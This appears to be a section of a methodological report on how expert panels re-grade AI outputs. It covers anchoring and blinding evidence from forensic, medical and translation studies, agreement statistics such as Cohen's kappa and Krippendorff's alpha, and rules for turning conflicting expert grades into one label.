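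Mathematicians have long used marking schemes that leave room for judgement. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had five experts grade 435 proofs written by language models, on the 0–7 scale used in mathematics competitions. A model drafted a scheme for each problem, and experts judged about 85% of the schemes reasonable. The graders used the schemes as a reference and gave credit for valid approaches the schemes did not cover.

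One of the schemes adds points for each step of the proof, subtracts one for a minor gap and caps the total when there is a serious fault. A proof with a flawed lemma, for example, can get at most 5. The cap adds a severity threshold to the weighted sum, so many correct steps can't outweigh a serious fault.

More than one expert graded 41% of the proofs, and for those proofs the grades were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. This is good agreement for a score, but it may not be enough for a correct-or-incorrect label. If a panel counts a proof as correct when it gets 6 or more, two experts who give it 5 and 6 disagree about whether it is correct.

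## Do experts judge differently when they know the first verdict or the author?

What experts know about an answer before they grade it can change their judgment, whether they list flaws, score the answer as a whole or follow a marking scheme. If they know that raters approved it, they may trust it more, which is a form of anchoring. They may also search it harder for flaws, because the panel exists to catch what raters missed. If they know that a machine wrote the answer, or which company's model did, they begin with expectations about its quality.

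Either reaction to the first verdict distorts the false approval rate. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, raters approved 120 of the 300 bad ones, a rate of 40%. Suppose experts who know the verdicts accept 30 of those 120 because a rater already had. The rate falls to 90/270, or 33%. If they instead look for missed errors and fail 40 good outputs that raters approved, it rises to 160/340, or 47%.

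### Experts who know an earlier verdict

The FBI once matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to an innocent man. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, used that mistake to test five fingerprint examiners with an average of 17 years' experience. For each examiner, they found a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match in a real case about five years earlier. A colleague then presented the pair as the FBI's mistaken match. The examiners had agreed to be tested covertly some time within a year, but did not know that this was the test.

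The examiners had unlimited time and their usual equipment, and were told to ignore the background story. Four of the five changed their verdict. Three said the prints definitely did not match, and one said there was too little information to decide. Two other experts who knew nothing about the story confirmed that all five pairs matched.

With five examiners, the 95% confidence interval for the share who change their minds runs from 28% to 99%. Nobody re-examined an old pair without being told the story, so some of the changes may have been ordinary inconsistency. "This is a famous mistake" is also a much stronger hint than "a rater approved this". Still, examiners changed their minds despite having unlimited time and being told to ignore the story.

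In *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022), specialists who diagnose skin samples under a microscope each judged 18 cases in two phases at least a year apart. In the second phase, they saw another pathologist's report before judging some of the cases, according to MDedge. The trial had 149 participants and 5,322 interpretations, according to Physician's Weekly (2022). Participants tended to make their diagnosis more severe when the other pathologist's was more severe, and less severe when it was milder.

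The earlier diagnosis also led some dermatopathologists to change a correct answer to an incorrect one. The effect was similar among those who said that prior diagnoses did "not at all" influence them, according to Medical Xpress' *Prior diagnoses influence dermatopathologists' interpretations* (2022). So a panel can't identify which members are influenced by asking them.

Prior information can also push experts away from the first verdict. In *Testing potential contextual bias effects during verification stage* (2009), fingerprint specialists checked comparisons after receiving someone else's conclusions. They became more reluctant to declare a match, gave fewer definite answers and made fewer errors than specialists without that information. This caution is probably good for a court, but on a re-grading panel it would leave more outputs without a usable label.

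In a similar experiment, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to put 50 breast X-rays into standard diagnostic categories. Each X-ray came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
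|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment had no unaided readings, so part of each gap may come from right suggestions helping readers rather than wrong ones misleading them. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans both with and without AI markings, some of which pointed to aneurysms that weren't there. Inexperienced readers called the scans with these false markings unremarkable 63% of the time without the AI and 23% of the time with it. Very experienced readers stayed at 63%. With only 30 readings per group, this doesn't prove that experience makes people immune, and the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study clearly weren't.

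Training people to be sceptical doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training, including in how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations, and that group scored 14 percentage points lower after adjustment.

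### When every output has already passed

A panel that receives only approved outputs effectively knows the first verdict on all of them. METR's maintainers, for instance, didn't know who had written each patch but knew that the patches had passed the tests. In the example of 1,000 outputs, 70% are right overall, but 84% (630/750) of the approved ones are right. An expert who knows this has good reason to lean toward accepting a doubtful answer.

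In breast cancer screening, two readers examine each woman's X-rays, and either can recall her for further tests. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* followed 99,013 screens in which the second reader didn't know the first one's decision. The second readers recalled 612 women whom the first readers had passed. Of these, 82 had cancer and the other 530 were false alarms. The first readers had therefore missed at least 82 of 698 cancers, or 12%.

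It is less clear how many of those cancers second readers would have missed if they had known that the first reader had passed the case. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) studied 1.1 million women at 43 English centres. For about a third of the women, the second reader couldn't see the first reader's decision. When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see the decision and 69.8% if they couldn't. When the first reader passed her, the second reader recalled her 2.3% of the time either way.

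On that evidence, experts move towards a visible rejection but not towards a visible approval. But a first reader passes about 95% of women, so a second reader who sees "passed" learns almost nothing. Raters who reject a quarter of outputs give a panel more information when they approve one. The centres also chose whether to blind, and first readers at blinded centres recalled fewer women too, which blinding the second reader can't explain. However, Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch study in which double reading caught 83% of cancers when blinded and 76% when unblinded, which suggests that some second readers did trust a first reader's "normal". The Dutch programme didn't arbitrate disagreements, so its figures may not carry over to England.

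### Translators who edited existing error lists

The closest test of an unblinded second look at model outputs comes from Google. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators marked errors in English–German and Chinese–English translations of news texts from WMT 2023. Three translators first marked each text from scratch. One later edited their own list of errors, deleting, changing or adding marks, and the other two edited each other's. Some also edited lists by two automatic systems, one based on GPT-4 and the other on Gemini. The translators did not know where each list had come from.

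To test whether translators trusted existing marks too much, the researchers planted false ones. They chose one document in each language pair and, in every segment, marked as a major error one or two words that none of the three translators had faulted. They mixed these marks with the real ones from whichever translator had marked the most, so that the false ones would stand out less.

The table shows what translators did with each kind of mark, as a percentage of the marks on the starting list. The first figure in each cell is for Chinese–English and the second for English–German.

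| Starting list | Deleted | Changed | Kept | New marks added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | 11 / 10 | 8 / 6 | 81 / 83 | 30 / 41 |
| Another translator's | 25 / 21 | 13 / 12 | 62 / 67 | 59 / 55 |
| An automatic system's | 29 / 25 | 23 / 28 | 48 / 48 | 174 / 202 |
| Planted false marks | 82 / 71 | 5 / 4 | 13 / 25 | – |

Translators removed most of the planted false marks, but the researchers had expected them to keep almost none. Translators also varied widely. The median translator kept 8.8% of the false marks in Chinese–English and 13.5% in English–German, while one English–German translator kept 78.8%. If a panel counts any output with a major error as wrong, each kept mark causes a segment to be counted as wrong for an error that nobody had originally marked there. A panel that edits existing error lists could plant some false marks to identify graders who keep many of them before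 counting their grades.

Planted marks test only whether people accept errors that aren't there. A short list could also lead the second reviewer to think there is little left to find. Translators working from scratch had marked 2.7 times as many errors as the automatic systems. By rough sums from the table, translators who began with an automatic list ended with about 2.5 to 2.8 times as many marks as it contained, roughly what they would have found unaided. So the short lists don't seem to have stopped them searching, though these figures are averages across translators.

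Even so, the second pass seems to have improved the lists. Riley and colleagues compared the translator who had edited their own list with the two who had edited each other's. Neither side saw the other's marks, so copying can't explain any agreement between them. When both sides had a second pass, their lists agreed more often on whether one translation was better than, worse than or equal to another. The agreement rate rose from about 0.53 to 0.57 for Chinese–English and from 0.57 to 0.65 for English–German. Overlap between the marked passages also rose, from about 0.31 to 0.37 and from 0.34 to 0.39 respectively.

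Some of the increase in overlap could be due to chance, since longer lists coincide more often. This is less of a problem for the ranking measure. Both measure agreement, so they can't rule out that a second pass makes everyone more likely to mark the same harmless phrases. But most of the change came from new marks, even when people edited their own work, most likely because they found errors they had missed.

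### Experts who know who wrote it

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tested the effects of an author label and a prior verdict in the same experiment. They gave 138 radiologists and 127 other physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had produced all the suggestions, but half of the participants believed theirs came from an AI system, and the rest believed theirs came from an experienced radiologist. Two of the eight suggestions were wrong.

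Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower when they thought it came from AI, and a full point lower when it was wrong. But the supposed source made no significant difference to their diagnoses. Wrong advice misled them whoever they thought had written it, and 28% of the radiologists misdiagnosed both of the cases that came with wrong advice. If a panel collects both quality scores and right-or-wrong labels, the author's identity may distort the scores more than the labels.

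The penalty may also depend on whether people have seen the supposed AI make mistakes. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* used the same materials but only correct advice, and the label barely changed the quality ratings.

Labels can matter more where quality is a question of taste. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took 30 pieces from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one small incident in 99 ways, and had GPT-4 write its own versions in the same styles. They asked 556 readers whether Queneau's version or GPT-4's fitted each style better. Readers chose the AI version 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% with the labels swapped. The texts were the same, so the 13.7-point gap between the correct and swapped conditions is entirely due to the labels.

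The human label included Queneau's name, so some of the effect may be respect for a famous author. The researchers repeated the test with neutral labels, but only with language models as judges. The models showed a stronger preference than people did, with a gap of 34.3 points, and this preference remained under the neutral labels.

Other studies find smaller effects, or none. In *Know Your Author* (2026), readers gave short stories an average of 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no label. None of the differences was statistically significant, but with roughly 250 readers in three groups, the study could easily have missed a real penalty of a few tenths of a point. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cites an experiment in which a line about AI help slightly lowered people's ratings of a news article. It also cites an analysis of real peer review, in which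 text that a detector attributed to a language model was associated with lower scores for weak papers but not for strong ones. The weak papers with such text may have been worse to begin with.

Readers still wonder about the author when they are told nothing. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers trusted research abstracts more when they knew a language model had helped write them. Without disclosure, they often became suspicious, even of abstracts that people had written unaided. They were poor at telling whether a model had helped, and relied on cues such as fluency and word choice.

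Few controlled studies seem to test how experts judge when they know which model wrote a text, and most of the available evidence comes from models acting as judges. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) swapped the names of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on texts the three had written. Gemini's preference for its own texts rose from 11% to 51% when those texts were labelled as Claude's. People who use one of these products every day may have favourites too, but the effect may not be the same size.

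### Ways to blind a panel, and what they cost

Hiding the author's name and the first verdict takes almost no effort. The English screening software shows the word "Entered" in place of the first reader's opinion. But independent experts disagree more, and somebody has to settle those cases. In Cooper's data, the two readers disagreed on 3.57% of women when the second was blinded and 3.37% otherwise, or about 2,000 more disagreements per million women. Among women the first reader had recalled, disagreement rose from 33% to 39% with blinding. Experts may also object, since most of the skin specialists preferred to see the earlier diagnosis.

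Hiding the verdict achieves little if experts see only approved outputs. They also need to see some rejected outputs and some known to be good, without knowing which are which. A panel that follows the earlier advice already grades 250 approved outputs and 50 rejected ones. Adding 50 known-good items, like the human-written patches in METR's study, would raise the grading cost by a sixth. Such items are hard to find for open-ended questions, and they only work if they look like the other outputs.

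Style can reveal an author even when the name is removed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight language models ranked medical answers, including their own. They favoured their own answers even when no names were shown, and showing the names reduced this bias by about 8%. Experts who read a lot of AI text may pick up on the same features of style, such as headings, stock phrases and the way an argument is set out.

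Researchers can remove some of these traces by giving every answer the same layout. Rewriting the prose is riskier, because the new wording may correct an error, add one, or remove the confident tone that fooled the raters. The experts would then be grading something the raters never saw. It is safer to leave the wording alone and ask the experts at the end to guess who wrote each answer. If they guess well, the blinding has failed, and the researchers can check whether the grades vary with the guesses.

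Another option is to have experts record a blind verdict before seeing the earlier one. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw an AI's opinion from the start, and eight saw it only after entering their own. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%.

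The AI showed a red flag only if its confidence was at least 60%, so findings just above and just below that threshold should be very similar. Radiologists who saw the AI first reported 48% of the findings just above the threshold and 20% of those just below it. For radiologists who made their own judgment first, the figures were 40% and 25%. The smaller difference suggests that the flag influenced them less. Anchoring was strongest on findings where the researchers expected radiologists to disagree, and nearly absent on life-threatening ones, so blinding probably matters most for doubtful outputs.

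Committing to a verdict before seeing the AI's didn't take longer (a median of 139 seconds per image, against 152), though reading times varied a lot. But the radiologists then hardly used the AI. They changed 70 of their 10,560 decisions, which was about 5% of the decisions where they had disagreed with it. People seem to anchor on their own verdicts too, so a panel that reveals the first verdict only after its experts have given their own should expect few corrections, even where they are justified.

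Seeing the AI's verdict first also made the radiologists agree more with each other. Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, was 0.55 in that group and 0.49 in the other. So when all the members of a panel have seen the same first verdict, high agreement among them is weak evidence that their labels are reliable.

### When an unblinded second look is worth having

An expert who sees the raters' verdicts can produce more accurate labels than a blind expert, yet those labels can be useless for judging the raters. Suppose an expert can't tell which 40 of 100 difficult outputs are right and which 60 are wrong. The raters do better, approving 36 of the right ones and 24 of the wrong ones. A blind expert who must choose will call all 100 wrong, since most are, and 60 labels will be correct. An expert who sees the verdicts does better to copy them, which makes 72 labels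 correct but hides the raters' 28 errors.

If the expert copies the raters, the raters' measured false approval rate is zero, however often they were fooled. Medicine has the same problem when the test under study helps to decide the final diagnosis. The blind labels are also wrong in this example, since they give a rate of 60% when the true rate is 24/60, or 40%. That is one more reason to let experts say that they can't decide. But the errors in blind labels at least don't depend on the raters' verdicts.

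Whether experts should see the first verdict depends on what the labels are for. If researchers want to measure how often raters approve wrong outputs, the labels have to come from experts who haven't seen the verdicts. If they want the best possible labels for training data or a test set, having a second expert edit the first one's work is often better. Riley and colleagues recommend their edited lists for testing automatic evaluation systems. Starting from an automatic list instead of from nothing cut translators' time by 12% in Chinese–English and 2% in English–German, and brought their marks closer to the lists that people had edited twice.

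Panels that need both blind and informed labels can collect them in two stages. The experts first grade blind, and the researchers lock those grades and use them to score the raters. The experts then see the raters' verdicts and comments and may revise their grades, and the revised labels go into the dataset.

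## How often do experts disagree with each other, and why?

Hiding the raters' verdicts stops experts from copying them, but the experts can still disagree with each other. Before researchers treat a panel's verdicts as the truth, they need to know how often another expert would have disagreed. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of outputs on which two experts give the same verdict, but it can be very misleading when flaws are rare.

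### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two experts judge 100 outputs that raters approved. Both call 90 of them right, both call 2 wrong, and they split on the other 8, with each expert calling four of those wrong. Their raw agreement is 92%. But each expert calls 94 outputs right, so they would agree on most outputs even if neither had read a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

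p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement the experts would reach by chance if each gave the same number of right and wrong verdicts but assigned them at random. In the example, p_e is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06, or 0.887. Kappa is then 0.033/0.113, or 0.29, which is closer to chance (0) than to perfect agreement (1).

The low kappa reflects a real weakness. Ten of the 100 outputs were called wrong by at least one expert, but the experts agreed on only two of those ten. The error rate among approved outputs would be 10% if one expert's objection is enough to count an output as wrong, and 2% if the experts must agree.

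Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, studied how AI models diagnose failures in large software systems. For 500 failures, they mapped how the fault had spread through the system, and two reviewers independently accepted or rejected each map. The reviewers agreed on 97.4% of the maps, but kappa was only 0.59 because they accepted 96.8% and 96.6% of them, which put chance agreement at 93.6%. Those rates imply that both reviewers rejected the same 10 maps and disagreed on 13 others. Two other checks in the study had raw agreement of 97.2% and 98%, with kappas of 0.53 and 0.73.

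To calculate Krippendorff's alpha, researchers divide the disagreement they observe by the disagreement they would expect if someone shuffled all the grades among the outputs, then subtract the result from 1. Alpha works with any number of experts, can be calculated when grades are missing, and can count a near miss as a smaller disagreement than opposite verdicts. In the example of 100 outputs, alpha is also 0.29. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) applies Krippendorff's usual thresholds, under which 0.80 or more is reliable and 0.67 to 0.79 is tentative.

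Both statistics depend on the outputs as well as the experts. Suppose two experts each label 96% of outputs correctly and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on about 92% of any batch, but their kappa will be 0.85 if half the outputs are wrong and 0.30 if 2% are. A panel that re-grades only approved outputs sees fewer errors, so it will tend to look less reliable than the same experts would on a mixed sample.

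Some statisticians regard this as a defect in kappa and prefer measures that are less sensitive to rare verdicts. For the 100 outputs, PABAK, which fixes chance agreement at 50%, gives 0.84, and Gwet's AC1 gives 0.91. Others think kappa should fall when a verdict is rare. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) recounts the reply by Kraemer and colleagues that it is hard for any measure to be reliable when the subjects are nearly all alike. Vach and Gerke, whom *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites, add that AC1 measures something different from kappa and so isn't a correction of it.

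Kappa's critics seem to have the weaker case when a panel looks for rare flaws, because even with a higher coefficient, the experts would still have agreed on only two of the ten outputs that at least one of them flagged. Researchers can avoid the argument by publishing all four counts (90, 4, 4 and 2 in the example).

A low coefficient doesn't always mean that raters disagree, though. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters scored how far models had recognised that a user was delusional. Alpha was slightly negative for the four models on which the raters agreed most, because those models almost never left the lowest stage and so there was little variation for the raters to detect.

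### How much experts agree in practice

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians judged five language models' answers to 200 medical questions. The physicians saw a reference answer, worked without discussion, and could abstain. Pairs of physicians agreed on 84.1% of the answers on average, with a kappa of 0.61. They agreed much less about how hard each question was (alpha 0.21), so a panel's reliability can depend on what it is judging.

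Physicians agreed less on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, where they decide whether a model's answer meets a written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, re-analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. Most cases had two graders, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them. Since about 77% of all verdicts were "met", that gives a kappa of roughly 0.36. OpenAI reported physician agreement of 55% to 75%, apparently using a score that gives equal weight to "met" and the rarer "not met" verdicts.

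*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), also from OpenAI, covered work such as legal documents and spreadsheets. Professionals from the relevant occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which, taking over an hour on average per comparison. They scored each comparison 1 if they preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders was 1 minus the gap between their scores, so a tie against a win counted as half agreement. The average was 70.8%. Graders who picked the winner by coin toss would average 50%, so the professionals were about two-fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

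Patwardhan and colleagues say that kappa and alpha are less suitable here because the scores are ordered, but weighted kappa and alpha can both handle ordered scores. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work is easiest to tell from a professional's, so the same graders will probably agree less as models improve.

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had three experts rate 200 conversations in which someone received emotional support. The supporters were people, so this is evidence about grading empathy rather than model outputs. The researchers measured the experts' agreement on 21 questions with a weighted kappa, which counts a two-step gap between ratings four times as much as a one-step gap. Kappa ranged from 0.11 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58.

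Other recent studies fall within the same range:

- In *Seeing Is Not Acting* (2026), two senior clinicians rated 40 attempts by AI models to work through clinical tasks, using standards set in advance. Their weighted kappa was 0.82.
- In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional support from language models. Their weighted kappa was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsing.
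- In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), two experts scored conversations for conflict resolution and project management. Their kappa was between 0.45 and 0.64, even after several rounds of training together.

The confidence intervals around these figures can be wide. The 0.80 for soothing, based on 60 items, has a 95% interval of 0.58 to 0.90. The interval for the two clinicians, 0.80 to 0.87, looks too narrow for 40 attempts.

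Agreement also depends on the grading scale, so it would be a mistake to rank these panels by their kappas. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026), two people graded the same model outputs on two scales. Their kappa was 0.68 on a yes-or-no scale and 0.54 on a five-level scale.

### Telling the causes apart

Experts can disagree because one of them made a mistake, because the criteria are unclear, because they hold different but defensible standards, or because nobody is sure of the facts. Kappa can't distinguish these causes. In the example of 100 outputs, suppose all eight disagreements arose because one expert was stricter, calling ten outputs wrong while the other called two wrong. Kappa would be 0.31, almost the same as before.

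Researchers can measure an expert's slips by showing them some outputs more than once. In *PriorProof* (2026), raters compared 12 pairs of mathematical proofs and saw each pair three times. Three raters each matched their own majority verdicts on 33 to 35 of the 36 showings, where random guessing would average 27. The researchers excluded a fourth, who matched on 28 and spent about seven seconds on each comparison instead of the expected 90 to 120. They devised this check only after computing results with all four raters, so it is weaker grounds for excluding someone than a rule set in advance would be.

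Having experts grade the same items twice also shows how much of their disagreement slips can explain. If experts give the same verdict both times on 90% of items, two experts with identical standards should agree about 90% of the time. If they agree only 78% of the time, slips account for 10 of the 22 points of disagreement, and something else causes the other 12. Researchers should leave enough time between the two gradings for the experts to forget their first answers.

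No physician in the HealthBench data graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the physicians' disagreement comes from slips. Borgohain and Mariathas think it could be a lot. They cite a study in which pathologists who reviewed the same breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

If one expert is stricter than another, their disagreements will mostly go in one direction. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, a second coder re-coded 43 days of conversation. All nine disagreements went the same way because the second coder had applied the definitions more strictly. If each disagreement had been equally likely to go either way, all nine would have gone the same way about once in 256 times.

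Physicians' differing strictness explains little of the disagreement on HealthBench. Differences between physicians account for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria account for 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to case-specific disagreement and slips. But their model has no separate term for the answer, so this share also includes variation from some answers meeting a criterion and others not. Based on the 22.5% disagreement rate, roughly 60 of those percentage points seem to come from physicians judging the same answer differently, and the other 22 from real differences between answers.

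Kumar's experts agreed well on whether a reply gave practical advice (a median kappa of 0.77), which anyone can point to in the text. They agreed poorly on whether it communicated an understanding of the person's feelings (0.29). Unclear criteria should lower agreement between every pair of experts, but one pair reached 0.62 on this second question, while the two pairs that included the third expert reached only 0.26 and 0.29. This suggests that two of the experts read the question the same way and the third read it differently, which an average over all three pairs would hide.

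Researchers can test whether a criterion's wording causes disagreement by rewriting it and having experts grade new outputs with the revised version. Kumar's experts had little or no training, so clearer instructions might have helped them. On HealthBench, the choice of criterion explained only about 4% to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, so rewriting a few bad criteria probably wouldn't reduce disagreement much.

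Experts from different fields can have defensible reasons for applying different standards. In *PHMForge* (2026), two engineers rated 30 test scenarios for AI systems that monitor industrial equipment. The researchers think the engineers disagreed about how realistic the scenarios were because one worked in aerospace and the other on rotating machinery. On seven scenarios, their ratings differed by at least two points on at least one question. Each engineer first reread the scenario alone with the other's score visible. If they still disagreed, they discussed it with a moderator, and the researchers then revised or dropped the scenario.

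A panel could diagnose its disagreements by looking at what resolves them. If re-reading alone resolves a disagreement, one expert probably made a mistake, though an expert who is shown the other's score may also just defer to it. If discussion resolves it, the experts had probably understood the criterion differently. If they still disagree once they understand each other's reasons, they are likely to differ about standards or facts. The maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of human-written patches that their projects had already merged, and they may have differed from their predecessors for any of these reasons.

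Experts who are unsure of the facts should abstain more often if the rules allow it. Philipp's physicians did, with the typical physician abstaining on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Missing information is a separate problem, which researchers can test for by supplying the information and asking again.

On HealthBench, physicians disagreed more often when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous than when the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself. They split on 28.0% of the first group and 13.4% of the second, which is almost the same as the 13.2% for cases with no uncertainty. That may be because physicians can agree that a treatment is disputed and also agree that a good answer should mention the dispute. But the uncertainty categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of it remains unexplained.

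### Agreement as a ceiling

If experts disagree, a first-round rater can't match them all, however good the rater is. If every answer in Philipp's study has one correct verdict and physicians make mistakes independently, agreement of 84.1% implies that each physician is right about 91% of the time. A perfect rater scored against one physician's labels would then appear to be wrong on about 9% of the answers. A rater as good as the physicians would match those labels only 84.1% of the time.

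Using the majority verdict of several experts raises this ceiling, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. However, *What Users Cannot See* warns that a model can agree more with the average of two experts than the experts agree with each other, even if the model is no better than either expert.

Philipp and colleagues compared each physician with the majority of the other nine and found an average kappa of 0.71. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.69 against the majority of all ten physicians, so it came close to the physicians without matching them. Comparing the model's 0.69 with the 0.61 for pairs of physicians would have wrongly made it look better than the physicians.

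Kumar and colleagues report a median kappa of 0.60 between a model and the experts, and 0.58 between pairs of experts. The comparison favors the model because its kappa is measured against the median of the three experts' ratings, which is steadier than any one expert's.

### One label or the spread of experts

Some researchers now ask whether a rater falls within the normal range of expert opinion instead of relying on a single label. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), three experts answered questions about cancer research papers. The researchers then added a model's answers to the experts' answers. If agreement didn't fall, they concluded that the model was answering like an expert.

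Supporters of this approach argue that scoring against a single label counts reasonable disagreement as error. If two of three physicians call an answer acceptable, a rater who sides with the third is marked wrong. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend keeping all the experts' verdicts so that readers can distinguish a mistake from agreement with a minority. They cite a calculation by Chen and colleagues that if experts reproduce their own reference labels only 70% of the time, an AI's measured agreement could fall anywhere from 40% to 100%.

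The main objection is that a rater can pass more easily when the experts are less reliable. On the multiple-choice questions in the cancer study, alpha was only 0.34. At least two of the three experts agreed on 92% of the questions, but this would happen 62.5% of the time if they were guessing among four options. When experts vary this much, a mediocre model can join the group without noticeably lowering agreement. Raters who share the experts' mistakes would also pass.

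Many questions also have one right answer, whatever the experts think, such as whether a dose is above the safe maximum. Philipp and colleagues obtained a majority label for 98% of their answers, so requiring a single label need not mean discarding much data. Calculating a false approval rate also requires a right-or-wrong label for every output.

Whether researchers should settle on one label depends on why the experts disagree. If the experts slipped or misread the criteria, researchers should work towards one label, because the differences carry no useful information. If the experts hold different defensible standards, it makes more sense to calculate the false approval rate separately for each expert's labels and report the range. Counting only the outputs on which all the experts agree would probably make the raters look better than they are. Experts tend to split on outputs whose flaws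 are hard to see, which a hurried rater is most likely to approve.

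## How should conflicting expert grades become one label?

A study that reports a single false approval rate needs a rule for turning several experts' grades into one reference label. The choice of rule can change the result several-fold. Suppose three experts grade 100 outputs that raters approved, and 60 outputs get no objections, 20 get one, 12 get two, and 8 get three. If one objection makes an output count as wrong, 40% of the approved outputs are wrong. By majority vote the share is 20%, and if all three experts must object it is 8%.

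The false approval rate also depends on the rule. Suppose raters approved 750 outputs and rejected 250. Those 100 outputs are a random sample of the approved ones, and the experts also grade 50 of the rejected ones. Of these 50, 5 receive no objections, 5 receive one, 10 receive two and 30 receive three. The Begg and Greenes correction then gives the following rates.

| Rule | Wrong among 100 approved | Wrong among 50 rejected | False approval rate |
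|---|---|---|---|
| Any objection | 40 | 45 | 57% |
| Majority | 20 | 40 | 43% |
| Unanimity | 8 | 30 | 29% |

The raters' verdicts and the experts' grades are the same in every row.

### Counting votes

Majority vote is the usual choice, and QuALITY used it to produce its gold labels. It works well if the experts are about equally good, are right more often than not, and make their mistakes independently. For example, if each of three such experts objects to 80% of wrong outputs and mistakenly objects to 10% of right ones, the majority will object to about 90% of wrong outputs and 3% of right ones.

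| Rule | Share of wrong outputs it catches | Share of right outputs it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any objection | 99% | 27% |
| Majority | 90% | 3% |
| Unanimity | 51% | 0.1% |

Majority vote does badly when one expert knows something the others don't. If the only heart specialist on a panel sees that a drug is dangerous for the patient described, two general practitioners can outvote the specialist. On a scale with several grades, three experts may also each choose a different one, leaving no majority.

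Labeling an output wrong if any expert objects makes sense when flaws are hard to see and experts rarely object without good reason. But this rule makes raters look worse, and more so as the panel grows. With five experts like those in the table, 41% of correct outputs would draw at least one mistaken objection. Labeling an output wrong only if every expert objects makes the raters, and the developer whose model they approved, look better. This effect also grows with the panel, because each added expert might miss the flaw. Under either rule, researchers can't fairly compare panels of different sizes.

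On a severity scale, keeping the most severe grade lets a single expert's objection decide the label. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes using this rule to choose the 500 programming problems that METR's maintainers later worked from. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 problems. Three developers graded each problem from 0 to 3 on two possible faults: a description too vague to work from, and tests that reject valid solutions. OpenAI kept the highest of the three grades for each fault and dropped the problem if either was 2 or more, or if a developer reported another major fault.

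This removed 68.3% of the problems. OpenAI chose the rule because a reviewer can easily miss a fault, and acknowledged that the filtering was "likely to be overzealous". That is reasonable for building a test set, where discarding a sound problem does little harm. But 68.3% probably overestimates the share of faulty problems, and a panel that used the same rule to measure raters would have the same difficulty.

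Even a rule this strict can't remove a fault that all three reviewers miss. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that some faults remained in the 500 problems. OpenAI found them by auditing 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently.

### Giving a senior expert the last word

Some researchers use only the most experienced expert's grades, an option that *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022) lists for outlining skin lesions in photographs. Others have a senior expert settle only the disputed items. Both approaches rely on the senior expert being more accurate than the panel on the hardest cases, which researchers rarely check.

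In the example of 100 approved outputs, the three experts split on 32. If a senior expert ruled on those, the share judged wrong could be anywhere from 8% to 40%, depending heavily on how strict that expert was. If the senior expert could see the panel's votes, anchoring might pull the rulings towards the majority.

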